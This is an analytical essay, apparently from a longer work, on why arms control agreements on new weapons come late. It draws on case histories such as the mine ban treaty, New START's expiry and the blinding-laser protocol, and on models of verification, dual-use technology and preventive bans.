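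Low usefulness can't fully explain why countries held back from using gas in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim. Gas might also have been useful against cities, where most people had no protection comparable to an army's, and Britain and Germany were already bombing each other to break morale. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation preserved the ban, helped by its simplicity, since "no gas" is much easier to follow than a rule about which targets a bomber may hit. The exceptions support this view, because those who used gas in that war, and Syria later, mostly used it on people who could not retaliate with gas.

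Treaties and general disgust have not been enough to stop states from building weapons that they can make in secret. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention while it was building a huge new germ weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s.

States have also shown restraint without a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both demonstrated anti-satellite weapons, then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s. The open case in the table therefore includes a period of restraint, but either side could have ended it at any time, and several countries have since destroyed satellites in tests.

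### The mine treaty, and the states that left it

The first rules on anti-personnel mines were among the slowest to arrive, though a later treaty banning the mines was among the fastest. The 1980 rules, a protocol to the CCW, required armies to keep mines away from civilians and to mark or record minefields. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. When CCW members met in 1995 to revise the protocol, only fourteen supported a ban, and the consensus rule let the others block it.

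In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) records that 122 countries signed in December 1997. The treaty took effect in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. Campaigners had been pressing for a ban since 1991, so about five years of preparation preceded Axworthy's invitation. The negotiators could also move quickly because they did not wait for the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined.

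The treaty still achieved a lot. Ninety-four countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of.

Countries can leave the landmine ban treaty in less time than they took to join it. A member can withdraw on six months' notice unless it is at war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December, and Finland's was due on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Ukraine, which is at war, says it has suspended the treaty, but Canada and the United Nations say the treaty does not allow this.

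Most of the 162 remaining members do not border Russia, and the exits do not show that they would leave too. But the exits suggest that some states had accepted the ban because they did not expect to need mines. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a report on Finland's decision by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes the decision above all to a new assessment of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine. Finland now plans to buy a million mines for about €100 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020.

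## Why agreements on new weapons come late

Two rivals who match each other's new weapons end up with roughly the balance of power they started with, and less money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that the world's armed forces used about 2.2 per cent of global output in 2016. Rivals could save money by agreeing not to build new weapons, but they rarely do. Political scientists and lawyers have proposed several reasons for this, most of which also help to explain why the few agreements that exist came late.

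### Usefulness and horror

Scharre and Lamberth distinguish between whether states want a limit on a weapon and whether they can make it work. States want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. A weapon can count as horrible because of the injuries it causes, the civilians it kills, or the danger that it will set off an arms race or upset the political order. Usefulness matters most. Most states have given up gas, but the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, which cause far more suffering.

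For a limit to work, states need a clear rule about what they may and may not do, armed forces that can follow it, and some way to see whether others comply. It also helps if few states have to agree. The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but they had only two parties and applied in peacetime. Earlier agreements help too. The ban on anti-personnel mines probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible.

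Governments have to guess how useful and how horrible a new weapon will be, and they are reluctant to give up one whose value they don't yet know. With poison gas, they found out only in war. Demand for a limit therefore often grows only after a war, when some armies already rely on the weapon.

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the legal scholar Sean Watts (2015) lists six qualities that affect whether a weapon can be regulated: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes, how far it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. Effective weapons win wars or reach targets that attackers could not reach before. Incendiary weapons can reach soldiers inside fortifications, and they remain lawful against combatants despite long campaigns to ban them. States were much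 more willing to ban weapons that leave fragments x-rays cannot detect, which make surgery harder but offer little military advantage. In 1899 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. They renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal.

Scharre and Lamberth say that a weapon's disruptiveness gives rulers a reason to seek limits on it, while Watts finds that limits on disruptive weapons nearly always fail. Both observations fit the medieval church's ban on the crossbow, which Watts thinks was meant to protect mounted nobles. The crossbow's threat to these nobles gave them good reason to want the ban and their enemies good reason to ignore it.

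These lists explain the past better than they predict the future, because historians know which weapons turned out to be effective and the negotiators did not. Still, they offer little hope for regulating weapons that AI might bring sooner. The weapons that states will hurry to build are likely to be effective and disruptive, and Watts finds that such weapons are hard to regulate.

### Inspections that reveal too much

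Coe and Vaynman consider fear of cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, incomplete because good enough inspections let states prove that they are not cheating, so neither side has to trust the other. But inspectors also see things they did not come to check. A visit to make sure that a base holds no banned missiles can also show how to attack the base. A deal needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping to the deal.

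Suppose openness runs from 0, for a closed country, to 1, for a country where inspectors may go anywhere at any time. A rival needs openness of at least 0.6 to be confident of catching cheating, but anything above 0.4 exposes the inspected state to too much danger. No level suits both, so there is no deal, although both would be better off with one. If better satellites lower the rival's minimum to 0.3, both states can accept any level between 0.3 and 0.4.

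Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance with the naval treaties without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them because they would have seen how low its stocks of war material were, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

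In Iraq the same problem contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing international inspectors. The most contentious sites were his palaces and the offices of the security service that both guarded him and hid the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.

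The 1987 missile treaty shows how negotiators can limit the secrets that inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The first round of talks had begun in 1980, seven years before the treaty.

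These three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off matters beyond a few unusual cases. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, points to another obstacle, which is conflicting political aims. The United States wants to preserve the present order and China and Russia want to change it, so in his view they cannot agree on what a stable balance would be. Coe and Vaynman would answer that even hostile states should prefer to reach the likely result of an arms race without paying for the race. But this argument holds only if both sides expect roughly the same result.

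### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Inspection is especially hard for dual-use technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. A rival needs closer inspections when the uses look alike, and those inspections reveal more secrets when the technology is widely used. The paper classifies 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, including some more than once because they changed over time.

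| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Examples | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits, with several workable ways to verify them |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Limits checked by intelligence services or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | Nuclear materials, germ weapons before 1953 | Intrusive inspections, or narrow rules |
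| Hard to tell apart | Widely | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 | Almost nothing |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. Inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft by visiting such a plant, and most states have accepted their visits. An inspector in a drone factory, however, might learn about military drones that an agreement does not cover, as well as commercial designs worth stealing. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection could expose other secrets. The only agreement covering this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

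A technology can become harder to control by treaty within a few years. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence agencies could tell what Soviet ones were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could therefore ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s, both armed forces and shipping companies were using satellites. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures needed to verify a ban could create an unacceptable risk.

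Long-range missiles became easier to limit over time. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT I agreements followed. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, and that a 1971 intelligence estimate stressed changes in the rockets themselves. Better satellites and the changes in the rockets probably both helped, but we can't separate their effects from a single case.

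Vaynman and Volpe's classification involves judgement, and they do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree. But their result matters here because biotechnology, drones and software, which AI may speed up most, are already in the group with the worst record. They expect military AI to join that group, and suggest that states agree to limit how they use such technologies instead of what they own. Other states can see an attack even when they cannot see a forbidden program, but they can then respond only after the damage is done.

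### Leads and vetoes

Arms control can also be a way to compete. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of negotiators' three aims, meaning limits that bind a rival more tightly than oneself. Britain and the United States, for example, imposed a naval ratio of ten to six on Japan. A state with a lead gains from limits that preserve it and loses from limits that remove it, and the reverse is true for its rival. Agreement is therefore easier when the two are about level, as the superpowers were in nuclear forces by the early 1970s. If a rival needs 25 years to catch up, a treaty may take at least that long.

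States may also delay because they hope for better terms. Both sides gain from a deal, but each also wants as much of the gain as it can get, an idea that Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces to Thomas Schelling.

Consensus rules let any state block an agreement. If fifty states are negotiating and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all fifty accept it is about 36 per cent. Real governments do not decide independently, since allies tend to move together, but one determined opponent can still block the text. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states have discussed autonomous weapons for years, works by consensus. Negotiators can proceed without the objectors, as they did with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but then the treaty may not bind the states that have most of the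 weapons.

### What happens when weapons change faster

Faster progress gives governments less time to learn what a weapon does before their armed forces depend on it. Watts finds that states sometimes accept limits on weapons they have not yet deployed widely, but that they take a long time to ban those they have. If a weapon goes from prototype to mass deployment in one year instead of ten, diplomats have a tenth as long to negotiate while agreement is easiest.

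Speed also makes cheating more tempting, because a secret programme is more likely to succeed before anyone notices it. Coe and Vaynman express this as a condition for a deal to hold. Leaving out the cost of the weapon and the lower value of gains in the future, it is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheater can lose if the deal collapses, and G is what it gains from having the weapon rather than being caught. The left side includes success as well as detection because, in the model, a state reveals a new weapon once it has one.

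Suppose S is 10 and G is 22. If secret work has a one in five chance of success, the deal holds as long as the rival would detect at least 30 per cent of unfinished attempts. If faster research raises the chance of success to one in three, the rival must detect at least 60 per cent. Faster research can therefore make an adequate inspection system inadequate, even though the weapon is no more valuable than before.

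Inspection methods may go out of date as weapons change. The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that experts developed a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. That worked because the missiles stayed much the same for years. If designs changed every few months, inspectors would need a new method for each one. Fujimoto and Benz add that there is not yet a universally accepted test of what an AI system might do.

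Rules also become outdated, as the SALT I limits on launchers did once each missile carried several warheads. In a faster arms race, a numerical limit could be outdated before the treaty took effect. One remedy is to base the rule on a weapon's purpose. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers covers any laser weapon designed to blind people permanently, whatever its power. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, judge the ban a success so far. But purpose is hard to prove when the same machine has civilian uses.

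It is less clear how frequent changes in the lead affect negotiations. If the lead changes hands every year, a state that is behind has reason to wait until it is ahead before negotiating, and by then the other side has the same reason to wait. But the leader also knows it may soon fall behind, which could make it more willing to settle.

### Reasons why speed could bring agreement forward

Uncertainty about who will win an arms race can make both sides want to avoid it. Suppose that winning gains a state 10 and losing sets it back 30. With even odds, it would lose 10 on average by racing, so it would prefer an agreement that leaves both sides where they are. It would race only if it thought its chance of winning was above 75 per cent. Rapid progress that keeps changing which side is ahead should push each side's estimate towards even odds.

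This argument has two problems. First, both governments may be overconfident. If each puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent, both will race, although at least one must be wrong. Second, the lead may stop changing hands. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading state could pull further ahead and would then have less reason to settle.

Shocks can also speed up bargaining, as the Cuban missile crisis did with the test ban, which needed no inspectors. But a proposed freeze on missiles still failed in 1964, partly because the United States could not tell Soviet missiles from space rockets without inspectors. A crisis can make leaders more willing to sign, but it does little to solve a technical problem they have not already worked on.

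Vaynman and Volpe cite research showing that flexible treaty provisions can let states benefit from cooperation now, even when they do not know how a technology will develop. New technology also sometimes makes verification easier, as satellites did in the 1960s.

### After New START

New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Russia had already stopped taking part in its transparency measures in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*. When the treaty ended, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal.

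Six months after New START expired in February 2026, there was still no new deal. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back into service and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, though this is Russia's account of American plans (Vesti, *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

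Unequal arsenals help explain this failure. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and Vaynman and Volpe suggest that it will not consider limits until it has caught up. Including China would also turn a two-state negotiation into a three-state one. The dual-use problem does not explain the failure, because long-range missiles are in the group that Vaynman and Volpe found easiest to control, and Washington and Moscow had decades of experience in checking each other's.

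The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same statement 41 years earlier (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They did not commit to any limits on their arsenals or say when the dialogue would begin, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

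## Banning weapons before they are fielded

Armed forces rarely give up weapons they already rely on, so one way to shorten the control lag is to agree on limits before they have the weapon. Preventive arms control means agreeing on limits before a weapon is fielded or widely used in war, and it can cover weapons that already exist in small numbers. According to a University of Oxford seminar notice, Neil Renic, who studies the ethics and law of war, distinguishes between regulating a weapon before anyone has used it in battle, while it is new and still rare, and after long and wide use.

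### Altmann's procedure

In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2005) sets out a four-step procedure for deciding what to ban. He starts from the Cold War, when hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and multiple warheads each made the military situation more dangerous, and states found it very hard to agree on reductions once the weapons were deployed. In his procedure, researchers first work out what a coming technology could do, then how armed forces would probably use it. They judge the results against a list of criteria. Finally, they design a limit and a way to verify it, which governments can negotiate.

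Altmann takes the criteria from earlier work by Neuneck and Mölling, who put them in three groups:

- Law: would the technology undermine existing or planned arms control treaties, break the laws of war, or be useful for weapons of mass destruction?
- Stability: would it make the military situation more dangerous, start an arms race, or spread to more countries and groups?
- People and society: would it endanger human beings, the environment, political systems or the infrastructure a society depends on?

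A firearm without metal, for example, does badly on the first group, because inspectors checking limits on small arms would have trouble finding it with their detectors.

Whoever designs a limit also has to consider legitimate uses of the technology and decide which activities to prohibit. A weapon goes through research, development, testing and acquisition before anyone uses it. Altmann (2017), in *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, defines a preventive limit as one that applies before acquisition, and says most precedents already prohibit development and testing. However, his list of precedents includes at least one treaty on weapons that had already been used, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed nearly eighty years after the gas attack at Ypres.

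The criteria include no method for weighing one danger against another, and almost every new military technology fails some of them. When Altmann applied them to nanotechnology, he found reasons to fear an arms race in practically every military use. He concedes that some of the scoring is arbitrary. The procedure gives governments good questions to ask, but they still have to decide which dangers justify a ban.

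### From bullets to balloons

In 1868 Russia invited other powers to St Petersburg to ban a bullet that its own army had developed. The original version was meant for use against ammunition wagons and exploded only against hard surfaces, but by 1867 a new version also exploded in soft targets, including people. Nineteen states signed the St Petersburg Declaration, which prohibits explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. But the signatories gave them up only "in case of war among themselves" (quoted in Finabel, 2026). Britain had asked for this restriction, according to *A matter of time* (Percy and Renic, *International Affairs*, 2025). The restriction left Britain free to use explosive bullets in its colonial wars.

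In the 1890s the British army found that its new rifle made small wounds that rarely killed at once. A factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded on impact and did much more damage. In 1898 members of Parliament suggested that the bullet broke international law. The government answered that it did not explode, but struggled to explain how it fitted the spirit of the St Petersburg Declaration. At the Hague conference a year later, other powers banned expanding bullets, partly because they expected the ban to hurt mainly Britain. Britain accepted the ban in 1907 to protect its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullet.

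Britain was already making expanding bullets when they were banned in 1899, so the ban was not preventive. But most powers agreed to it within a few years of the bullet's appearance, whereas the median lag for the weapons compared earlier was 16 years. The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration was one reason they could move so fast.

The same conference limited its ban on dropping bombs from balloons to five years because delegates expected a more accurate airship soon. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed an extension. Britain had refused to ratify the original ban, but now wanted to renew it because aircraft threatened its naval supremacy. The renewal had little effect without the leading air powers. States also extended the rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attack "by whatever means". Four years later, an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs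 from an aircraft.

### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Armies were already using lasers to measure the distance to a target, and a similar beam can burn a retina. Government experts discussed the subject in 1974 and 1976, but some thought such weapons were unlikely in the near future. In 1975 and 1976, however, American companies won contracts to develop laser weapons for helicopters, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996).

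Sweden and Switzerland tried again at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in the weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. But Peters notes that conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, while blinded soldiers never do. The experts disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited deliberate blinding, but most wanted a specific rule.

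Governments agreed in 1993 to hold a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, mainly to revise its rules on landmines, and Sweden insisted that the conference also be able to add new protocols. By January 1995, 25 states supported a ban on blinding lasers, and only the United States opposed any such ban.

In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a 33-kilogram laser at an arms fair in the Philippines, with a brochure saying it could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) gives its advertised range for injuring the naked eye as two to three kilometres. On 31 August the US Army ordered fifty rifle-mounted lasers, the first of about 2,500 it planned to buy. The next day the US defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and backed negotiations on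 a ban. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser five weeks after ordering it.

Campaigners and members of Congress had put pressure on Perry, who found little enthusiasm for the weapon among senior officers. The United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding one. The Marine Corps also worried that enemies could use them on its own troops. Doswald-Beck writes that the campaign was helped when weapons appeared for sale, because many ministries had assumed such weapons were still far off.

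The conference in Vienna set aside four half-days for the subject and adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995. The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* lists 110 parties as of July 2024.

Protocol IV bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if this is only one of their combat functions. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200, meaning that the victim cannot see at 20 feet what a healthy eye sees at 200. States must also take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people with their other lasers.

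The protocol does not ban developing, making or storing the weapons. Ten states wanted to include production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the protocol also has no inspections or sanctions and does not require states to disclose stocks. It exempts blindness that is a side effect of attacking optical equipment. A laser aimed at binoculars does not damage them, but the lenses concentrate the beam on the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate and therefore still illegal, but the text leaves room for dispute. Weeks after the conference, a US Army legal memorandum claimed that the protocol banned only mass blinding, not the blinding of individuals. Perry rejected that reading in May 1996.

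*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memo, says that nobody has ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. The organisation's own 1995 report makes this hard to accept in full. Norinco had a model for sale, and American military intelligence thought that Iraqi or Iranian troops had probably injured eyes with tank rangefinders in the 1980s, possibly on purpose. Still, there is no sign that any army has fielded blinding lasers in large numbers.

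### Antarctica, orbit, the seabed and the weather

Some early bans cover a place or a method of fighting rather than a particular device. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 prohibits military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent, and its main members may inspect any station there at any time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 prohibits fixing them to the ocean floor more than twelve nautical miles from the coast. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 prohibits hostile manipulation of natural processes with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects.

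The convention on environmental modification came after the United States had already tried weather modification in war. Its aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam between 1967 and 1972 to try to wash out supply routes with rain. But the convention also covers artificial earthquakes and tidal waves, which nobody has learned to make.

No state is confirmed to have broken the central ban in any of these four treaties. The nuclear powers gave up little by complying, because they could already reach any target with missiles on land and in submarines. The Soviet Union came close to breaking the ban in space from 1969, when it deployed a missile that could fly part of an orbit before dropping its warhead. The United States did not treat this as a violation. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use in orbit against satellites. Russia denied it, but vetoed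 a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban. Satellites are far more valuable targets now than they were in 1967, so a state may have more to gain by breaking the space treaty.

### Whether failed rules still help

Percy and Renic want people to judge an early rule by both its effect on the weapon and the later law that builds on it. They examine explosive bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers, and conclude that acting early nearly always has some value. Once a weapon becomes a subject of law, it rarely stops being one. An early rule gives later negotiators language and comparisons to use, and governments that break it feel they have to explain themselves.

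When France bombed German factories in 1915, it said they were making poison gas. Lawyers drafted a code for air warfare in 1923 that no country adopted, yet the League of Nations cited it when condemning the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. A Tokyo court treated the code as customary law in 1963 when it ruled on the atomic bombings. Formal treaty rules on bombing followed in 1977, almost eight decades after the balloon ban of 1899.

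This is good evidence that the idea survived, but weaker evidence that the 1977 rules depended on it, because the destruction of cities in the Second World War gave governments reason enough to write new rules. The thesis is also hard to refute, because even a failed early rule can be counted as material for the next one. The bullets are a better example, since British ministers had to defend the dum-dum against the 1868 text almost as soon as they had the bullet. Even if Percy and Renic are right about bombing, a rule that takes 78 years to mature does not shorten the exposure window for the people living through it.

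In 1980 David Collingridge described a problem that affects early rules, and an ICRC (2019) article applies it to autonomous weapons. While a technology is young, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become difficult. Delegates in 1899 banned gas projectiles, but Germany later released gas from canisters instead. The delegates also banned dropping bombs from balloons, before the aeroplane was invented. Percy and Renic counter that law can adapt, as it did when states extended the ban on exploding bullets to expanding ones. But the two kinds of bullet caused similar wounds and had similar uses, whereas aircraft soon became far more useful than balloons, and the law did not keep up with them.

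People who want to ban a weapon before it is used cannot point to its victims. The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan argued in 1899 that no one could yet prove gas shells to be inhumane. For laser weapons, the ICRC addressed this problem by comparing them to gas. Its 1994 brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, showed soldiers blinded in the First World War on its cover. Such a comparison works only if the new weapon causes a familiar injury. Biologists who want to halt work on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, have no similar picture to show.

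Some feared weapons never arrive, and Percy and Renic cite the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who calls premature regulation "jumping the gun". The ban on artificial earthquakes has done no obvious harm, but diplomats have limited time for negotiating such bans. President Clinton told members of Congress in February 1995 that talks on lasers could divert attention from landmines, which were already maiming people. Peters found this unconvincing because the same members were leading the campaign against mines. In a blog post for the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, Renic suggests that the best opportunity for control comes when people expect a battle-ready version soon. Waiting until then would avoid many false alarms and fits the events of 1995, but it leaves very little time to act.

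The most damaging objection is that early bans succeed only when armed forces lose little. The Secure World Foundation, in a guide to how treaties are made, lists "weapons of relative military obsolescence" among the areas where arms control has worked. Lasers fit this description because they needed a clear line of sight and the person firing could not easily tell whether the beam had hit. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement, the political scientist Justin Canfil asks why states so often pay to build weapons before banning them. The American laser programme suggests one answer, since the Pentagon found out how little it needed the weapon by trying to build it.

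Percy and Renic agree that a ban has its best chance when the weapon has little military value. They add that some states may also support banning a weapon that is expected to be powerful because they fear falling behind, as Britain did in 1907, though its support was not enough. The campaign for the laser ban probably stopped a weapon that some armies would otherwise have bought, though none badly needed it. The US Army had a $275 million programme for its rifle lasers, and the ICRC warned that such weapons could cost no more than an ordinary rifle.

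### When early bans have held

| Early ban | What armed forces gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Little, since ordinary bullets also disable | Purpose mostly respected, exact text not |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Little, until aviation improved | Expired without an effective renewal |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unknown at the time | Broken in the First World War |
| Military activity in Antarctica, 1959 | Very little | Held |
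| Mass-destruction weapons in orbit, 1967 | Little, given other missiles | Held so far |
| Mass-destruction weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Little, given missile submarines | Held |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Little, since results were uncertain | No confirmed breach |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Little, given other weapons | Mostly held |

Where a ban held, armed forces had other ways to do the banned weapon's job. Fast progress makes such bans less dependable, because a useless weapon can become useful before the treaty takes effect. In the eight years from 1899 to 1907, bombing from the air became something several great powers refused to give up.

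The laser campaign also had plenty of time. It took 22 years from Sweden's proposal to the protocol, but still finished first because the weapon took about twenty years to get from early contracts to the market. If development had been ten times faster, the lasers of 1995 would have been on sale by about 1977, eighteen years before the protocol. Diplomats would no doubt have moved faster with the lasers already on sale, and in 1995 they needed only a few months. But the ICRC had spent the previous six years collecting evidence and building support, and armies could have bought many lasers in that time.

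Speed could help in one respect, by making states more willing to accept a ban. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting warned that rich countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, and Human Rights Watch says this helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. If rivals can copy a weapon within months, its inventor has even less to gain from refusing a ban.

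A rule based on a weapon's purpose, like the one on lasers, also becomes outdated more slowly than the 1899 rules that named balloons and projectiles.

Apart from the Antarctic Treaty, these early bans had little or no verification. That was tolerable because members had little reason to cheat, but a ban on a useful weapon would need much more verification. Uppsala University (2026) finds that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. In 2017, Altmann thought traditional methods could work for another two decades, given political will. After that, he expected small and widely available technologies to require inspections anywhere at any time, and he was unsure that armed forces would accept them. Faster research would make traditional methods inadequate sooner.

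Altmann answered the complaint that terrorists do not sign treaties by arguing that only states could develop sophisticated weapons, so a ban among states would largely keep them from terrorists too. If AI enables small groups to develop such weapons themselves, a treaty between governments will not be enough to stop them.

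## How new weapons programmes are missed or detected in time

Governments can begin work on a defence or a treaty before a weapon exists only if they know that someone is developing it. When a defence takes fourteen years, as in the earlier example, each year of warning can shorten the exposure window by a year. But a useful warning depends on five steps. The weapons programme has to produce signs, such as unusual purchases or new buildings. Spies, satellites or inspectors have to collect them, analysts have to interpret them, and leaders have to believe the analysts and then act. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, all five would work only about one time in three.

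*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) judges intelligence warnings by degrees, whereas reviews of intelligence failures often treat them as either successes or failures. It separately assesses the analysis, how well that analysis moves through the government, and how leaders respond. An unwilling superior may hold up an accurate report, or it may reach a minister who is too busy to read it or does not trust its author.

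### Kinds of technological surprise

A technological surprise is a capability, or a use of one, that an opponent did not expect or did not prepare for in time. *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a National Academies study of US Army research, lists four types of surprise, taken from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency.

| Type of surprise | Example |
|---|---|
| A breakthrough in science or engineering | American stealth aircraft, designed to avoid Soviet radar |
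| Secret progress with known technology | Britain's breaking of the German Enigma cipher |
| Faster progress than expected | British radar in 1940, which was better than Germany's |
| A new use of existing equipment | Germany's massed tank divisions in France in 1940 |

American engineers based stealth aircraft on the work of a Soviet physicist, so the side that was surprised had the underlying idea first.

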